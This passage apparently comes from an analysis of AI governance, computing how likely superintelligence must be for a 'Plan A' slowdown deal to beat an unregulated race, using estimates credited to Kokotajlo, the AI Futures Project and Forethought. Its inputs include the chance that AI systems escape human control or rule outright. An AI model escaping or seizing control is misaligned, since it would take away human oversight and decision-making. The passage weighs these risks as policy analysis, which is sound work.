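Plan authors also have to be careful about combining their two main warnings. Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI in a race, and in that case no company or president would end up in charge. Suppose that AI systems escape control in 60 percent of races to superintelligence, and that a small group takes power in four-fifths of the rest. The chance that humans concentrate power is then

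0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32,

and the threshold rises to 37 percent. The more strongly someone believes in loss of control, the less they can rely on the argument about human concentration. They have a graver reason to want a slowdown, but it does not answer a critic who asks specifically about power among people.

One could count rule by AI as a concentration of power, which would make the race risk 0.92. The regime would then need the same treatment, since Kokotajlo gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Adding this to the original 0.15 makes the regime's risk 0.30, so the threshold becomes

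(0.30 − 0.05) ÷ (0.92 − 0.05) ≈ 0.29, or 29 percent.

A regime might also collapse or break down in part, and the AI Futures Project gives Plan A nearly even odds of doing so. If a failed deal simply returned the world to the original race, the threshold would stay at 22 percent, though the regime would do less good. The danger is that companies would resume the race with far more chips, as Forethought warns. Suppose the deal has an even chance of collapse and that the race risk afterwards is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The total risk with the regime is then

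0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.65*p*) = 0.10 + 0.325*p*,

which is lower than 0.05 + 0.45*p* only if *p* is above 40 percent. Plan A's switches and exposed data centres are meant to keep that later race from being more dangerous than the first, so on these numbers their failure would nearly double the probability of superintelligence needed to justify the deal.
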